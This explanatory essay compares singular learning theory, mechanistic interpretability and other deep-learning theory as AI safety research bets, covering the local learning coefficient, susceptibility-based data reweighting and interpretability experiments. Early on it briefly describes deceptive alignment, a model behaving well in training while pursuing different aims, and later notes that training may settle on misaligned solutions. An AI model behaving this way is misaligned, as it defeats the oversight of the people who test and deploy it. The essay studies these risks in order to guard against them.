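# Singular Learning Theory Compared with Mechanistic Interpretability and Other Deep Learning Theory as Research Bets

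## Four research programmes and how to value a bet on them

Several research programmes try to explain how neural networks, the systems behind modern AI, come to behave as they do. Many of the people who fund and staff them are concerned about safety. They expect AI to become far more capable, and they want reasons to trust it before anyone trains or deploys it, which later testing cannot provide. Money and experienced researchers are scarce, so the practical question is which approach should get the next share of each.

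All of this research is a bet because it costs money now and may come to nothing. The sums are already large. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving is backing Resolution, a new non-profit whose founders come from the UK AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory to AI safety. In its launch post, Resolution set out a portfolio of research bets and said it knew of none that was highly likely to succeed alone.

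### Networks, loss and training

A neural network is a mathematical function assembled from many simple steps. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, the parameters, of which a large language model has billions. To train a network, developers choose an architecture (the arrangement of the steps), collect training data and pick a loss, a single number that is high when the network's outputs are far from the desired ones. They then run gradient descent, which works out the direction of change in the parameters that lowers the loss fastest, takes a small step that way, and repeats:

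θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the slope of the loss along each parameter, and η for the step size. Researchers often picture the loss as a landscape over all possible parameter settings, with training moving downhill. A network generalizes when it also does well on inputs that were not in its training data.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that an experimenter can record every parameter, gradient and intermediate value of a network at every step of training. They think networks are still hard to understand because billions of parameters interact and the data have a structure that nobody has managed to describe simply. As a result, developers control the training procedure without choosing what the network learns.

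That matters for safety because most current safeguards focus on behaviour. Developers train models on human ratings of their answers, and testers try to provoke bad behaviour before release. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, argues that such measures are not robust against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training although its actual aims differ. A tester who sees only outputs may be unable to tell that model from a trustworthy one.

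### What each programme studies

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a theory of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators have developed over about two decades. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over all parameter settings and updates it to a posterior distribution as data come in. Textbook results assume that different parameter settings always give different models, but neural networks break this assumption. In many of them, one can double the weights feeding into a unit, halve the weights leading out of it, and get exactly the same function. Daniel Murfet, who left a tenured post in pure mathematics to apply the theory to AI safety, told Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that the theory is mainly about how different kinds of slack in the parameters trade off against one another, and why Bayesian learning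 might prefer solutions with more slack. Watanabe's free-energy formula gives the exact trade-off between slack and accuracy. Full success would mean knowing which solutions training will settle into, and when a network's internal organisation changes, well enough to intervene. UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, argues that this would be useful because training runs with the same architecture can end in quite different places. One model may memorise where another generalises, or use tools harmlessly where another might develop deceptive tendencies. Murfet told Filan that it remained unclear whether the sudden transitions the theory predicts matter in very large models.

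Mechanistic interpretability studies networks that have already been trained. Researchers look for the internal parts and steps that produce a behaviour, then test each proposed explanation by intervening on the network, for instance by deleting a part's output and seeing how the prediction changes. A set of parts that together carry out an identified computation is called a circuit. The work began with image networks, whose early layers turned out to detect edges, and later moved to language models. By mid-2024 researchers could extract human-readable features from models with billions of parameters. Researchers differ on what would count as full success. Those whom Barez and colleagues class as "ambitious" want a complete account of a network's mechanisms, which would let an auditor look directly for a hidden aim. "Pragmatic" researchers would settle for tools that help with particular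 safety tasks. Barez and colleagues organise their survey around whether understanding how models work makes them safer, and they end it with a list of open problems.

A third group of researchers treats training as a physical process and looks for its laws. They study how networks behave as their layers become infinitely wide, and they work with small models whose training can be solved exactly. Simon and colleagues call the theory they see emerging "learning mechanics". They want it to start from a first-principles description of training, make numerical predictions that experiments can refute, and describe the training process, internal representations and final parameters together. Success would reduce trial and error in choosing training settings, give developers predictive tools for designing datasets, and give safety work a firmer foundation. But the theory would deliberately leave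 out detail. Its quantities are aggregates, like the pressure of a gas, so even a complete learning mechanics might have little to offer an auditor who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer.

Researchers in the remaining programme work without a general theory. They train many models, vary one thing at a time and record the regularities. The best known of these are scaling laws, which are power laws that relate a model's loss to its size, training data and computing power. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025), a survey of research priorities, describes current work as formalizing and forecasting how new capabilities emerge as models grow. It cites one group that used small models' scores on particular tests to anticipate new behaviour in larger ones, and another, at Anthropic, that proposed a way to forecast failures at the scale of real deployment. If the programme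 fully succeeded, researchers could reliably forecast, before an expensive training run, what the resulting model could do and how it might fail, even if they didn't know why the forecast worked. The weakness is that these regularities are supported only in the range where researchers have checked them, and the models that worry people most lie outside that range.

These programmes overlap. Simon and colleagues count scaling laws among the evidence for their theory. Barez and colleagues list the study of how models develop during training as one of six orientations within interpretability, and they define SLT's central quantity in an appendix. Anyone adding up spending by programme therefore has to decide where to count such work.

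### The local learning coefficient

SLT's central quantity turns the idea of slack into a number. Take a parameter setting w* at the bottom of a valley in the loss landscape, where the loss is an average over all the data the world could produce and not only over the training set. Allow the loss to rise by a small tolerance ε above its value at w*, and measure the volume V(ε) of nearby settings that stay within the tolerance. As ε shrinks, so does the volume. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapt a result of Watanabe's about the rate:

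V(ε) ~ c ε^λ

The constant c does not affect how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance does. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which depends on both the data and the architecture. Multiplying the tolerance by a factor a multiplies the volume by a^λ, so each halving of an already small tolerance adds λ bits to the information needed to locate the acceptable settings. When λ is low, many settings remain acceptable even under a strict tolerance, and in that sense the solution is simple.

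If a model has two parameters, u and v, and its loss is u² + v², the settings with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε. The exponent of ε in the area is 1, so λ = 1. In general, if the loss rises quadratically in each of d independent directions, λ = d/2. This is the value for what statisticians call a regular model with d parameters.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) introduces the idea with the loss K(u,v) = (u + v)². Only the sum of the parameters matters, so raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. The loss is below ε when u + v lies between −√ε and √ε, which is a strip along the line u = −v in the (u, v) plane. The size of the neighbourhood under study fixes the strip's length, and its width is proportional to √ε. Its area therefore shrinks as ε^(1/2),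 which gives λ = 1/2, whereas a regular model with two parameters would have λ = 1. If ε becomes a hundred times smaller, the strip shrinks to a tenth of its area, while the disc in the regular case shrinks to a hundredth.

The loss can also constrain a direction more weakly. If it rises as u⁴, the condition u⁴ < ε leaves an interval whose length scales as ε^(1/4), so that direction contributes 1/4 to λ, where a square would contribute 1/2. A direction that does not change the loss contributes 0. When the loss is a sum of such terms in separate directions, the contributions add, so u² + v⁴ gives 3/4. Murfet's example for Filan was a loss that looks like a sum of eight squares in a space of ten parameters, which gives λ = 4.

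Losses that don't split up so neatly require the theory's harder mathematics. Lau and colleagues give the example w₁²w₂⁴, which is zero wherever either parameter is zero, so its lowest points form two crossing lines. Around the line w₂ = 0 the loss rises only as a fourth power, so the low-loss region is far wider there than around the other line, and its width sets the exponent, λ = 1/4. The loss has no curvature in any direction where the lines cross, so someone who measured only curvature there would count no constrained directions and get λ = 0.

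### What a bet is worth

A funder comparing programmes like these is choosing among uncertain payoffs, and the standard tool is expected value. Let p be the chance that a programme succeeds at all, q the chance that a success, if it comes, comes before people need it, and W its worth in that case. Then

expected value = p × q × W

Each term involves a judgement. The size of p depends on what counts as success, and a pragmatic interpretability researcher can reasonably claim a higher p than an ambitious one, but with a smaller W. The size of q depends on how fast AI develops. Resolution's founders think superintelligence may arrive within a few years, and they give two to three years as an example of how soon theory would have to start changing how the largest models are trained. On that view, a correct theory that arrives in 2040 is worth little. A funder who expects slower AI progress can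 use the same p and W and rank the programmes differently.

W is the difference in worth between a world with the result and a world without it. If another group would have reached the same result a year later, W is the worth of having it a year earlier. W should also subtract any harm the result does. One respondent to the survey by O'Brien and colleagues worried that advances in AI's dual-use capabilities could offset the safety benefits of research on scaling.

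The formula so far values a whole programme, while a funder decides about the next million. Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out that version in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Write z for the total resources that people have already put into a problem, and suppose that an extra dollar raises the chance of a solution this year by k/z, where k is a constant. If B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, the extra dollar is worth

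k × B / z

The formula divides by the money already spent, so if two programmes have equal prospects and equal benefits, the one that has received a tenth as much money offers ten times the return on the next dollar. An essay listed in *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* similarly suggests that, as a first approximation, returns to whole fields grow with the logarithm of spending, so each doubling of the budget buys about the same gain.

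In Cotton-Barratt's simplest model, k equals p / ln(y/z), where z is total spending so far and p is the chance of a solution by the time total spending reaches y. Because of the logarithm, k is not very sensitive to how much effort a problem needs. If p stays the same, k is only twice as large for a problem that needs a hundred times the effort already spent as for one that needs ten thousand times. Some problems cannot be solved soon however much is spent, and for these Cotton-Barratt adds a separate correction that can take the value close to zero. Sceptics and enthusiasts of deep learning theory disagree mostly about that correction.

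His model needs an adjustment for AI safety. He assumes that a solution brings benefits every year after it is found, so a late one is still worth having. If the solution has to come before a dangerous system does, the benefits after that date may collapse, and the result has to be multiplied by the factor q. The spending term, z, is also hard to estimate for SLT. Resolution lists SLT with several other areas, including game theory and methods for supervising models more capable than their supervisors, so an outsider cannot work out SLT's z from the $160 million.

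The values of the four programmes cannot simply be added, because the value of improving one programme's chances can depend on how likely the others are to deliver. A funder who scores each programme separately and backs the highest scorer misses this. Suppose a safety result needs the output of two programmes, A and B, which deliver independently with probabilities p_A and p_B. The chance of getting both is p_A × p_B, so a small improvement in A's chances is worth more the likelier B is to deliver. If either output would be enough, the chance of getting at least one is 1 − (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B), and the same improvement is worth less the likelier B is to deliver. As an invented example, if p_B rises from 0.2 to 0.4, an extra percentage point for A doubles in value when both outputs are needed and loses a quarter of its value when either is enough.

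Several researchers give reasons to expect the need-both pattern at least some of the time. Resolution's founders write that SLT might show when to intervene in training but not what behaviour to aim for, and they expect partial success in one area to fill gaps left by partial success in another. Ji and colleagues see a similar fit between SLT and interpretability. Interpretability researchers assemble their accounts by hand, one task and one moment of training at a time, whereas SLT's measurements can run automatically over a whole network but cannot identify the computation behind a change. Simon and colleagues hope that interpretability will become the biology of deep learning and their own theory its physics. All of these researchers work on the combinations they recommend, and none of them estimates the size of the gain.

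There are no agreed figures for p, q or W either. The nearest thing is a survey by O'Brien and colleagues, who invited 515 researchers and got ratings from 53. Respondents rated research areas from 1 to 5 on importance and on tractability, meaning whether $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two averages gave each area a "promise" score out of 25. Emergence and task-specific scaling scored highest, at 21.25. Validating and applying interpretability methods scored 17.5, but feature and circuit analysis, which is close to the core of mechanistic interpretability, scored 10.86. Theoretical foundations of deep learning scored 8.89. Optimization and loss landscape analysis, the area nearest to SLT, scored 4.67, the lowest of the 76 areas with enough ratings to rank.

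These scores are weak evidence. Three people rated the loss-landscape entry, and three or four rated the top-ranked area. Six or seven rated circuits, but they disagreed more than respondents did on all but one other area. The two-year window also puts slow, long-term research at a disadvantage, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. A funder with a longer horizon could reasonably set the ranking aside, but would have no other survey to replace it, since O'Brien and colleagues describe theirs as the first to rank technical safety research across the whole field.

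## The case for singular learning theory

Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland and their colleagues at Timaeus start from the observation that developers align models today mostly by choosing training data. In a 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland went through the main techniques. Training a model to predict the next word of internet text gives it general abilities, and safety fine-tuning applies the same procedure to examples of helpful conduct. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own answers. Scores from an automatic checker of mathematics or code make it reason better, and scores that reflect human preferences make it behave better. Hoogland also argued that data matter more than the other ingredients, because one architecture trained on different datasets gives completely different models, while different architectures trained on the same data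 often develop very similar internal representations.

Choosing data is an indirect way of choosing behaviour, however. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes how patterns in the data shape the loss landscape, which influences where training ends up. The final parameters contain internal structure, such as circuits, that determines what the model does with inputs unlike those it trained on. Developers choose the data and test the resulting behaviour, but training runs that look equally good can produce networks that work differently inside and behave differently once deployed.

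The research agenda is to understand the middle of the chain well enough to work along it in both directions. "Reading" a model means inferring its internal algorithm from the shape of the loss around its parameters, the idea being that the geometry reflects the algorithm. For example, if a neuron outputs zero on every input, its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the model's output, so the unused neuron appears in the landscape as a flat direction. "Writing" a model means working out which training data would produce a structure the developer has chosen.

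### The argument from steam engines

Hoogland uses the history of the steam engine to argue for having a theory at all. In the early 1800s engineers improved the engine by tinkering, and engines ran at higher and higher pressures. In 1817 a boiler on a steam packet exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. A House of Commons committee recommended wrought iron instead of cast iron, safety valves, and pressure tests before use. It also asked for research into the laws connecting pressure and temperature with efficiency. The deeper answers came later, from thermodynamics, the kinetic theory of gases and the study of sudden mechanical failure.

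Hoogland thinks AI is at the same point. Guardrails are like safety valves, and tests for dangerous capabilities are like pressure tests. Scaling laws are like the early gas laws because they describe an overall trend without explaining it, and they are much worse at forecasting particular abilities. He expects testing alone to eventually fall short because developers keep pushing models into new conditions.

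Theory eventually helped, but the history doesn't show that safety had to wait for it. The committee's valves, iron and tests didn't depend on thermodynamics. By Hoogland's rough dating, the theory began to arrive twenty to fifty years after the committee's request. A similar delay would be too late for a funder who expects superintelligence within a few years. The analogy is more persuasive to someone who thinks that one accident with a very capable system could be irreversible, because engineers could not then learn from accidents.

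A related argument is that theory makes each experiment more informative. Suppose a researcher finds that a certain mix of data delays the formation of a certain circuit. By itself, the finding applies only to that model and that mix. If a general formula predicted it beforehand, the finding also supports the formula, and therefore its predictions about untested models. This holds only if failed predictions count against the formula and the experiment succeeds for the reason the formula gives. One of the main SLT experiments, described below, only partly meets the second condition.

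### Free energy and the choice between solutions

Physicists came to understand heat by replacing energy with free energy, which includes a term for microscopic motions that nobody can track one by one. SLT does something similar with loss. Suppose a Bayesian learner has seen n examples. The posterior probability of a region U of parameter space is proportional to

Z_n(U) = ∫_U exp(−n L_n(w)) φ(w) dw

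where L_n(w) is the average loss of setting w on the n examples and φ(w) is the prior, the probability density before any data arrive. The integral is large if the region contains settings with very low loss, or if it contains a great many settings whose loss is nearly as low. The free energy is F_n = −log Z_n(U), so a region with lower free energy has higher posterior probability. Watanabe proved that for large n, under technical conditions,

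F_n ≈ nL + λ log n

Here L is the lowest loss in the region, λ is the region's local learning coefficient, and log is the natural logarithm. The formula leaves out smaller terms, which grow no faster than log log n.

The first term, nL, measures accuracy. Each additional example adds another L, so the effect of a difference in accuracy grows in proportion to the amount of data. The second term, λ log n, measures how small a volume of settings remains plausible given the data. After n examples, the factor exp(−n L_n) has almost eliminated any setting whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n. The volume law from the previous section implies that the settings within that tolerance fill a volume of about c n^(−λ). Minus the logarithm of this volume is λ log n, plus a constant.

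In an invented example, solution A is simple and slightly inaccurate, with a loss of 0.10 and λ = 10. Solution B is more accurate but more complex, with a loss of 0.09 and λ = 30. The table shows their free energies as the amount of data grows.

| Examples (n) | F for A | F for B | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 169.1 | 297.2 | A |
| 10,000 | 1,092.1 | 1,176.3 | A |
| 19,800 | 2,078.9 | 2,078.8 | about equal |
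| 50,000 | 5,108.2 | 4,824.6 | B |

The two are equal when 0.01n = 20 log n, near n = 19,800. Before that point the posterior favors A, even though B fits better. The change is abrupt because the difference in free energy is the logarithm of the odds. At 19,000 examples the odds are more than 1,100 to 1 for A, and at 21,000 they are about 57,000 to 1 for B. Either halving the gap in loss or doubling the gap in λ moves the switch to about 42,600 examples. If the two losses were equal, the solution with the lower λ would remain favored no matter how much data arrived.

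This is why the theory suggests that learning happens in stages. A real network has many candidate solutions. As n grows, the posterior should stay near one of them for a while, then jump to another that is more accurate (lower loss) and more complex (higher λ). Experimenters can look for these jumps, but they have to assume that the steps of ordinary training play roughly the same role as additional examples do for a Bayesian learner.

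Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the same formula to warn that a learner with too few examples can settle on a simple but misaligned solution. This can happen even when the data specify the intended behaviour perfectly, so that the solution the developers wanted has the lowest loss. They present this as a possibility in Bayesian statistics and say that applying it to networks trained by gradient descent is a hypothesis.

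The coefficient also explains, for a Bayesian learner, why large networks generalize better than statisticians once expected. With n training examples, the learner's error on new data from the same distribution exceeds the best achievable error by about λ/n. For a regular model with a billion parameters, λ would be 500 million, so the excess would be small only with far more than 500 million examples. In a neural network, many parameter changes barely affect the outputs, so λ can be far lower. Hoogland describes this as solving generalization "in quotes", since the result holds for large n and for data from the training distribution. Most safety worries concern data from other distributions.

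### Measuring structure in trained networks

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large transformer, the type of network behind current language models, so researchers estimate it by sampling. They start from the trained parameters w* and apply stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a noisy form of gradient descent, with an added pull back towards w*. They then compute

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss over the samples − loss at w*)

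where β sets how strongly the loss counts against the noise. If the solution has plenty of slack, the parameters can wander without much increase in loss, and λ̂ is small. In a valley with ten independent quadratic directions, each direction adds about 1/(2nβ) to the average loss, so the estimate is 5, which is the correct value.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) checked these estimates against compression in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They proved that λ log n is the leading term in the description length needed to communicate a good solution to someone who already knows the architecture. A less formal argument then links λ to quantization, the common practice of rounding each parameter to one of a few allowed values, because more slack should allow coarser rounding. They tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models with many saved checkpoints, at sizes up to 6.9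 billion parameters. They rounded each checkpoint's parameters more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5, then compared the number of allowed values at that point with the checkpoint's estimated LLC. The relation was close to linear over a large part of training, with R² = 0.98 for the models shown in the main results.

The check is valuable because rounding doesn't involve SGLD. But Urdshals and colleagues left some checkpoints out of the straight-line fits, and both quantities grow during training, so some agreement would be likely even if they were only weakly related. They acknowledge the main weaknesses, which are that the estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true LLC. An estimate with a consistent bias could still rank checkpoints correctly.

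Researchers first looked for stages of learning in much smaller models, usually a transformer with about three million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Hoogland and colleagues trained this model for 50,000 steps on a collection of public text and tracked its geometry throughout. Their work and a companion study found that such models first learn pairs of adjacent tokens (the word pieces that a language model reads), then longer sequences, and only later learn to continue repeated phrases and match nested brackets. Hoogland told Filan, in *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, that changes in the local geometry did seem to accompany changes in the algorithm the model was running. The two-solution example predicts this pattern, but the evidence is still a correlation in very small models, and an observer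 could have found many of the same stages by testing the model's abilities directly.

The weight-refined LLC measures the slack in one component of a model while all other parameters are held fixed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) applied it to each head in these two-layer models throughout training. The curves for different heads begin alike and then separate by type. At the end of training, heads that carry out a simple algorithm have low values. These include induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Heads that have memorized many short sequences have high values.

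The choice of data also adds information. When the researchers measured complexity on text rich in computer code, the induction heads' values rose and separated from one another, and further analysis showed that one head specialized in punctuation and syntax. Another version of the measurement fell for the first layer while still rising for the second. This led the team to suspect that information was moving between layers, and they then found a previously unknown circuit that helps match nested brackets. Hoogland thought techniques other than the LLC could also sort the heads into types, and the team still needed ablations, the deletion tests that interpretability researchers use, to confirm that the two layers were cooperating.

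### Predicting the effect of a change in data

The LLC is a single number for a model or a component. To connect structure with particular training examples, the programme uses a quantity it calls susceptibility, after the physicists' term for how far a material's magnetization changes in an applied field. Let φ be any property of the network that depends on its parameters, such as the loss due to one attention head. If a developer gives one training example z slightly more weight, the posterior shifts and the average of φ shifts with it. The susceptibility is the rate of that shift, and it equals

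χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ_z − L)

where ℓ_z is the loss on the example, L is the average loss, and the covariance runs over parameter settings sampled near the trained one. Suppose that φ tends to be high in those samples where the loss on z is low. More weight on z favours exactly these settings, so φ will rise. The attraction of the formula is that it predicts the effect of changing the data without retraining. It holds for small changes.

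Computing this for every component and many examples gives a table with a row for each component and a column for each example. A standard decomposition of the table pairs patterns in the data with groups of components. In the three-million-parameter model, one of the strongest pairs joined repeated phrases in the text to the heads of the induction circuit, although the method had no prior information about induction. *Patterning*, the January 2026 paper discussed next, also cites a comparison in which about half of the clusters of susceptibilities in a 14-million-parameter Pythia model matched features that a quite different method, sparse autoencoders, had found in a larger one. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that split a model's activations into many separate features.

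Researchers now make these measurements on larger models. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) computed susceptibilities for Pythia models from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using 16 to 40 GPUs for up to five days per experiment. Ji and colleagues are working on linking SLT with mechanistic interpretability at a similar scale.

### Choosing data to obtain a structure

Wang and Murfet (2026) reverse the calculation in *Patterning*. They choose a change in the model's internal properties and solve for the smallest change in the data that should produce it.

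In one experiment they targeted the induction circuit. They used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely tied to it, then trained new models with those tokens weighted at zero, one, two or four times normal, with four models for each setting. At zero weight the induction heads almost entirely failed to form. Higher weights made them form earlier and more strongly, and models at four times normal weight often had three such heads, while ordinary models had one or sometimes two. The experiment shows that susceptibilities alone could identify the right tokens. The loss of the circuit at zero weight is less informative, because a sceptic could have guessed that removing the training signal for repetition would prevent a repetition circuit from forming.

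Another experiment is harder to explain away. Wang and Murfet trained networks to say whether a string of brackets closes correctly, but left out of the training data every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, such as "))((". A network can then get every training example right either by checking the nesting, which is the correct rule, or by only checking that the two numbers are equal. The omitted strings show which algorithm a network has learned, because a network that checks nesting rejects them and one that counts accepts them.

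Both algorithms fit the training data perfectly, so under the free-energy formula the choice between them depends only on λ. Adding examples that raise one algorithm's λ should therefore steer training towards the other. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks and picked out the kinds of string that affected the two algorithms most differently. They made more strings of each kind and trained 100 new networks on each modified dataset. With the original data, average accuracy on the held-out strings was 0.310, since most networks had learned to count. With added strings that raised λ for the nesting algorithm, the average fell to 0.004 and all 100 networks counted. With strings meant to have the opposite effect, the average rose to 0.497.

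Both algorithms give the same answers on all the added strings, so the experimenters never showed the networks which rule was right. Changing how the networks generalize without that direct evidence is the programme's strongest result for safety so far. But the intervention worked in a way Wang and Murfet hadn't intended, which matters for the argument for theory. The strings in the last case should have raised λ for the counting algorithm, but λ fell for both algorithms, and much further for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes were too large for a formula about small ones.

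The first practical use came in September 2026, when Wang, Donoway and Murfet applied the theory to a reward model with nine billion parameters in *Patterning in Practice*. Developers use reward models to score a chatbot's answers during training, and these models tend to favour long and heavily formatted answers. In the human preference data these models learn from, people chose the longer of two answers 56 to 63 per cent of the time, and training amplifies this mild preference.

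The test was RM-Bench, a benchmark in which the right answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy part and the wrong answer does in the Hard part. Wang and colleagues computed how each of 74,508 training pairs affected the model's loss on the benchmark's parts. They then solved for weights on the pairs that should make the model worse on Easy and better on Hard, and retrained it on the reweighted data with five random seeds.

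| Measure | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | −14.0 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | −1.5 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | +14.2 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | −0.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | −1.4 |

The model became much less swayed by style, as the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from about 45 points to 17, but it did not get better at judging answers overall. Accuracy in the Easy part also fell by 44.1 points on harmless questions that touch on safety but that a model should answer. Because each weight belongs to a particular training pair, the team could trace much of this fall to 2,112 pairs in which people had rejected a short refusal in favour of a much longer answer. The reweighting had cut the influence of these pairs. Restoring their normal weight reduced the fall to 13.3 points and kept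 the gain on Hard. A finer target, which treated each subject area separately, nearly removed the fall, but it gained only 10.2 points on Hard and lost 4.3 on RewardBench 2.

It is unclear how much of this result counts as a success for SLT. The gain is comparable to the best result for SteerRM, a rival method that suppresses formatting features found by sparse autoencoders. SteerRM gained up to 13.2 points on Hard, on a different model, and requires no training. Wang and colleagues targeted benchmark losses rather than internal components, so their experiment tests the link from data to behaviour more than the links in between. They used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the result, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings. They also note that the method is closely related to training-data attribution, which estimates how individual examples affect a model's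 predictions. They calculate that the reweighting was far too strong for the small-change formula to guarantee anything. In their view, the formula supplied a direction, and only experiment showed that the direction still worked at that strength.

The method also needs a lot of compute. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours of GPU time, and each new target requires a full retraining. Reusing the weights would spread that compute over several models. The weights from the nine-billion-parameter model raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a two-billion-parameter model of the same Gemma 2 family and by 13.6 points in one with 27 billion. On Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture, they raised it by only 2.8 points, compared with 9.2 for SteerRM.

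## The case for mechanistic interpretability

Wang and Murfet had to change the training data and train new networks to find out whether their calculations worked. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability can change the internal state of an existing network while it runs and see at once whether the output changes. They don't need to know how training produced the parameters, so they can work on whichever model a developer is about to release.

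### From a behaviour to a circuit

A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Each layer reads these lists and adds to them. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns each list into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the highest-scoring token is the model's top prediction for what comes next. To explain a behaviour, researchers must find out what the intermediate activations contain and which parts of the network write and read that information.

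Mechanistic interpretability researchers begin with a behaviour narrow enough to test. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) uses prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues with "8".

The next step is to propose a mechanism. The model might link the words about webs directly to the number. Or it might first identify the animal as a spider, store that in its activations, and then look up how many legs a spider has. The second hypothesis predicts that a variable (the animal) will appear in the middle layers, before the answer does.

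Researchers then look for the variable. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that they train to recognise a chosen concept from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not be using it. Gurnee and colleagues read the activations with a new method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. They measured how a small change to an activation h at a given layer alters the final-layer activations, for the same token and all later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

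J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying an activation by J, and then by the model's output matrix, gives a ranked list of the words that such an activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging over many prompts removes effects specific to any one of them. On the spider prompt, "spider" ranked high in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

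The decisive test is to change the variable. Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens direction in activation space. The team measured how far the activation extended along the "spider" and "ant" directions, swapped the two amounts, and left everything else unchanged. The model then answered "6", the number of legs an ant has. If the model had gone straight from webs to the number, the swap should have made no difference.

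To test more than one prompt, the researchers repeated the experiment on 50 questions of this kind, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Another possible explanation was that the "spider" direction partly encoded "8", so that swapping the animals also swapped the answers directly. If so, swapping the animals and swapping the numbers should take effect at the same depth in the network, but the animal swap took effect about 17 per cent earlier.

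This experiment finds a variable but doesn't identify which parts of the network handle it, as a full circuit analysis would. Kevin Wang and co-authors worked out a well-known example of a circuit in 2022. They studied how a small model correctly completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In their account, some attention heads detect that John appears twice, others use this to steer the model away from John, and others copy the remaining name.

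To test a group of heads, researchers run a second sentence in which Mary is the giver, save what the heads output, and insert it into the run on the original sentence. They then track the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Suppose, to invent some numbers, that this difference is 3 on the original sentence, −3 on the altered one, and −1.5 on the original with the inserted outputs. The share of the behaviour that depends on these heads is then

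(3 − (−1.5)) / (3 − (−3)) = 0.75

Researchers test the whole circuit by replacing the output of every other part of the network with its average over many inputs and checking that the behaviour remains. They also remove the circuit and check that the behaviour disappears. Both tests can mislead because later parts of a network sometimes compensate for a missing one.

### Splitting activations into features

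A circuit is easier to understand when each of its parts has one clear meaning. Single neurons often don't, because the same neuron can respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover those directions. It turns an activation x into a large set of feature strengths f_1 to f_m, none of them negative, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

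x̂ = b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_m d_m

Each d is a direction that the SAE learns, and b is a fixed offset. In the standard version, researchers train the SAE to minimise

|x − x̂|² + α (f_1 + f_2 + … + f_m)

The squared term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, the other term penalises using many features at once, and α sets the balance between them. For an activation of 1,000 numbers, an SAE might learn 16,000 features and use about 50 for any one token (these figures are also invented).

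An SAE learns features without labels for what they mean. Researchers, or another language model, read the passages in which a feature is strongest and write a description. Researchers can then strengthen or suppress the feature and see whether the output changes as they would expect from the description. Features can also serve as the parts of a circuit. To make an attribution graph, which is a diagram of the model's computation on a particular input, researchers estimate how much each feature contributed to later ones.

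The method rests on the assumption that activations are sums of a few directions. Barez and colleagues discuss its known faults, such as features that never activate, duplicate one another or split one concept into several, and features that change when researchers retrain the SAE from another random start. They also cover several successors, including transcoders, which learn to imitate a layer's computation through sparse features instead of rebuilding a single activation. They think the field still lacks a standard way to judge its explanations, and they propose a common framework for doing so.

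### What the workspace experiments found

The "workspace" in the Anthropic paper's title comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared space that all of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues argue that Claude has something that works similarly, which they call the J-space. It consists of combinations of a few J-lens directions. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

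The J-space accounts for at most about a tenth of the variation in the activations, yet much of the reasoning seems to pass through it. The team built representations of intermediate concepts without using the J-lens and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Swapping only the inside part changed the answer as predicted on 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping only the much larger outside part did so on 28 per cent. That figure fell to 6 per cent when the team held the relevant J-space values fixed, so most of the outside part's effect had also come through the J-space.

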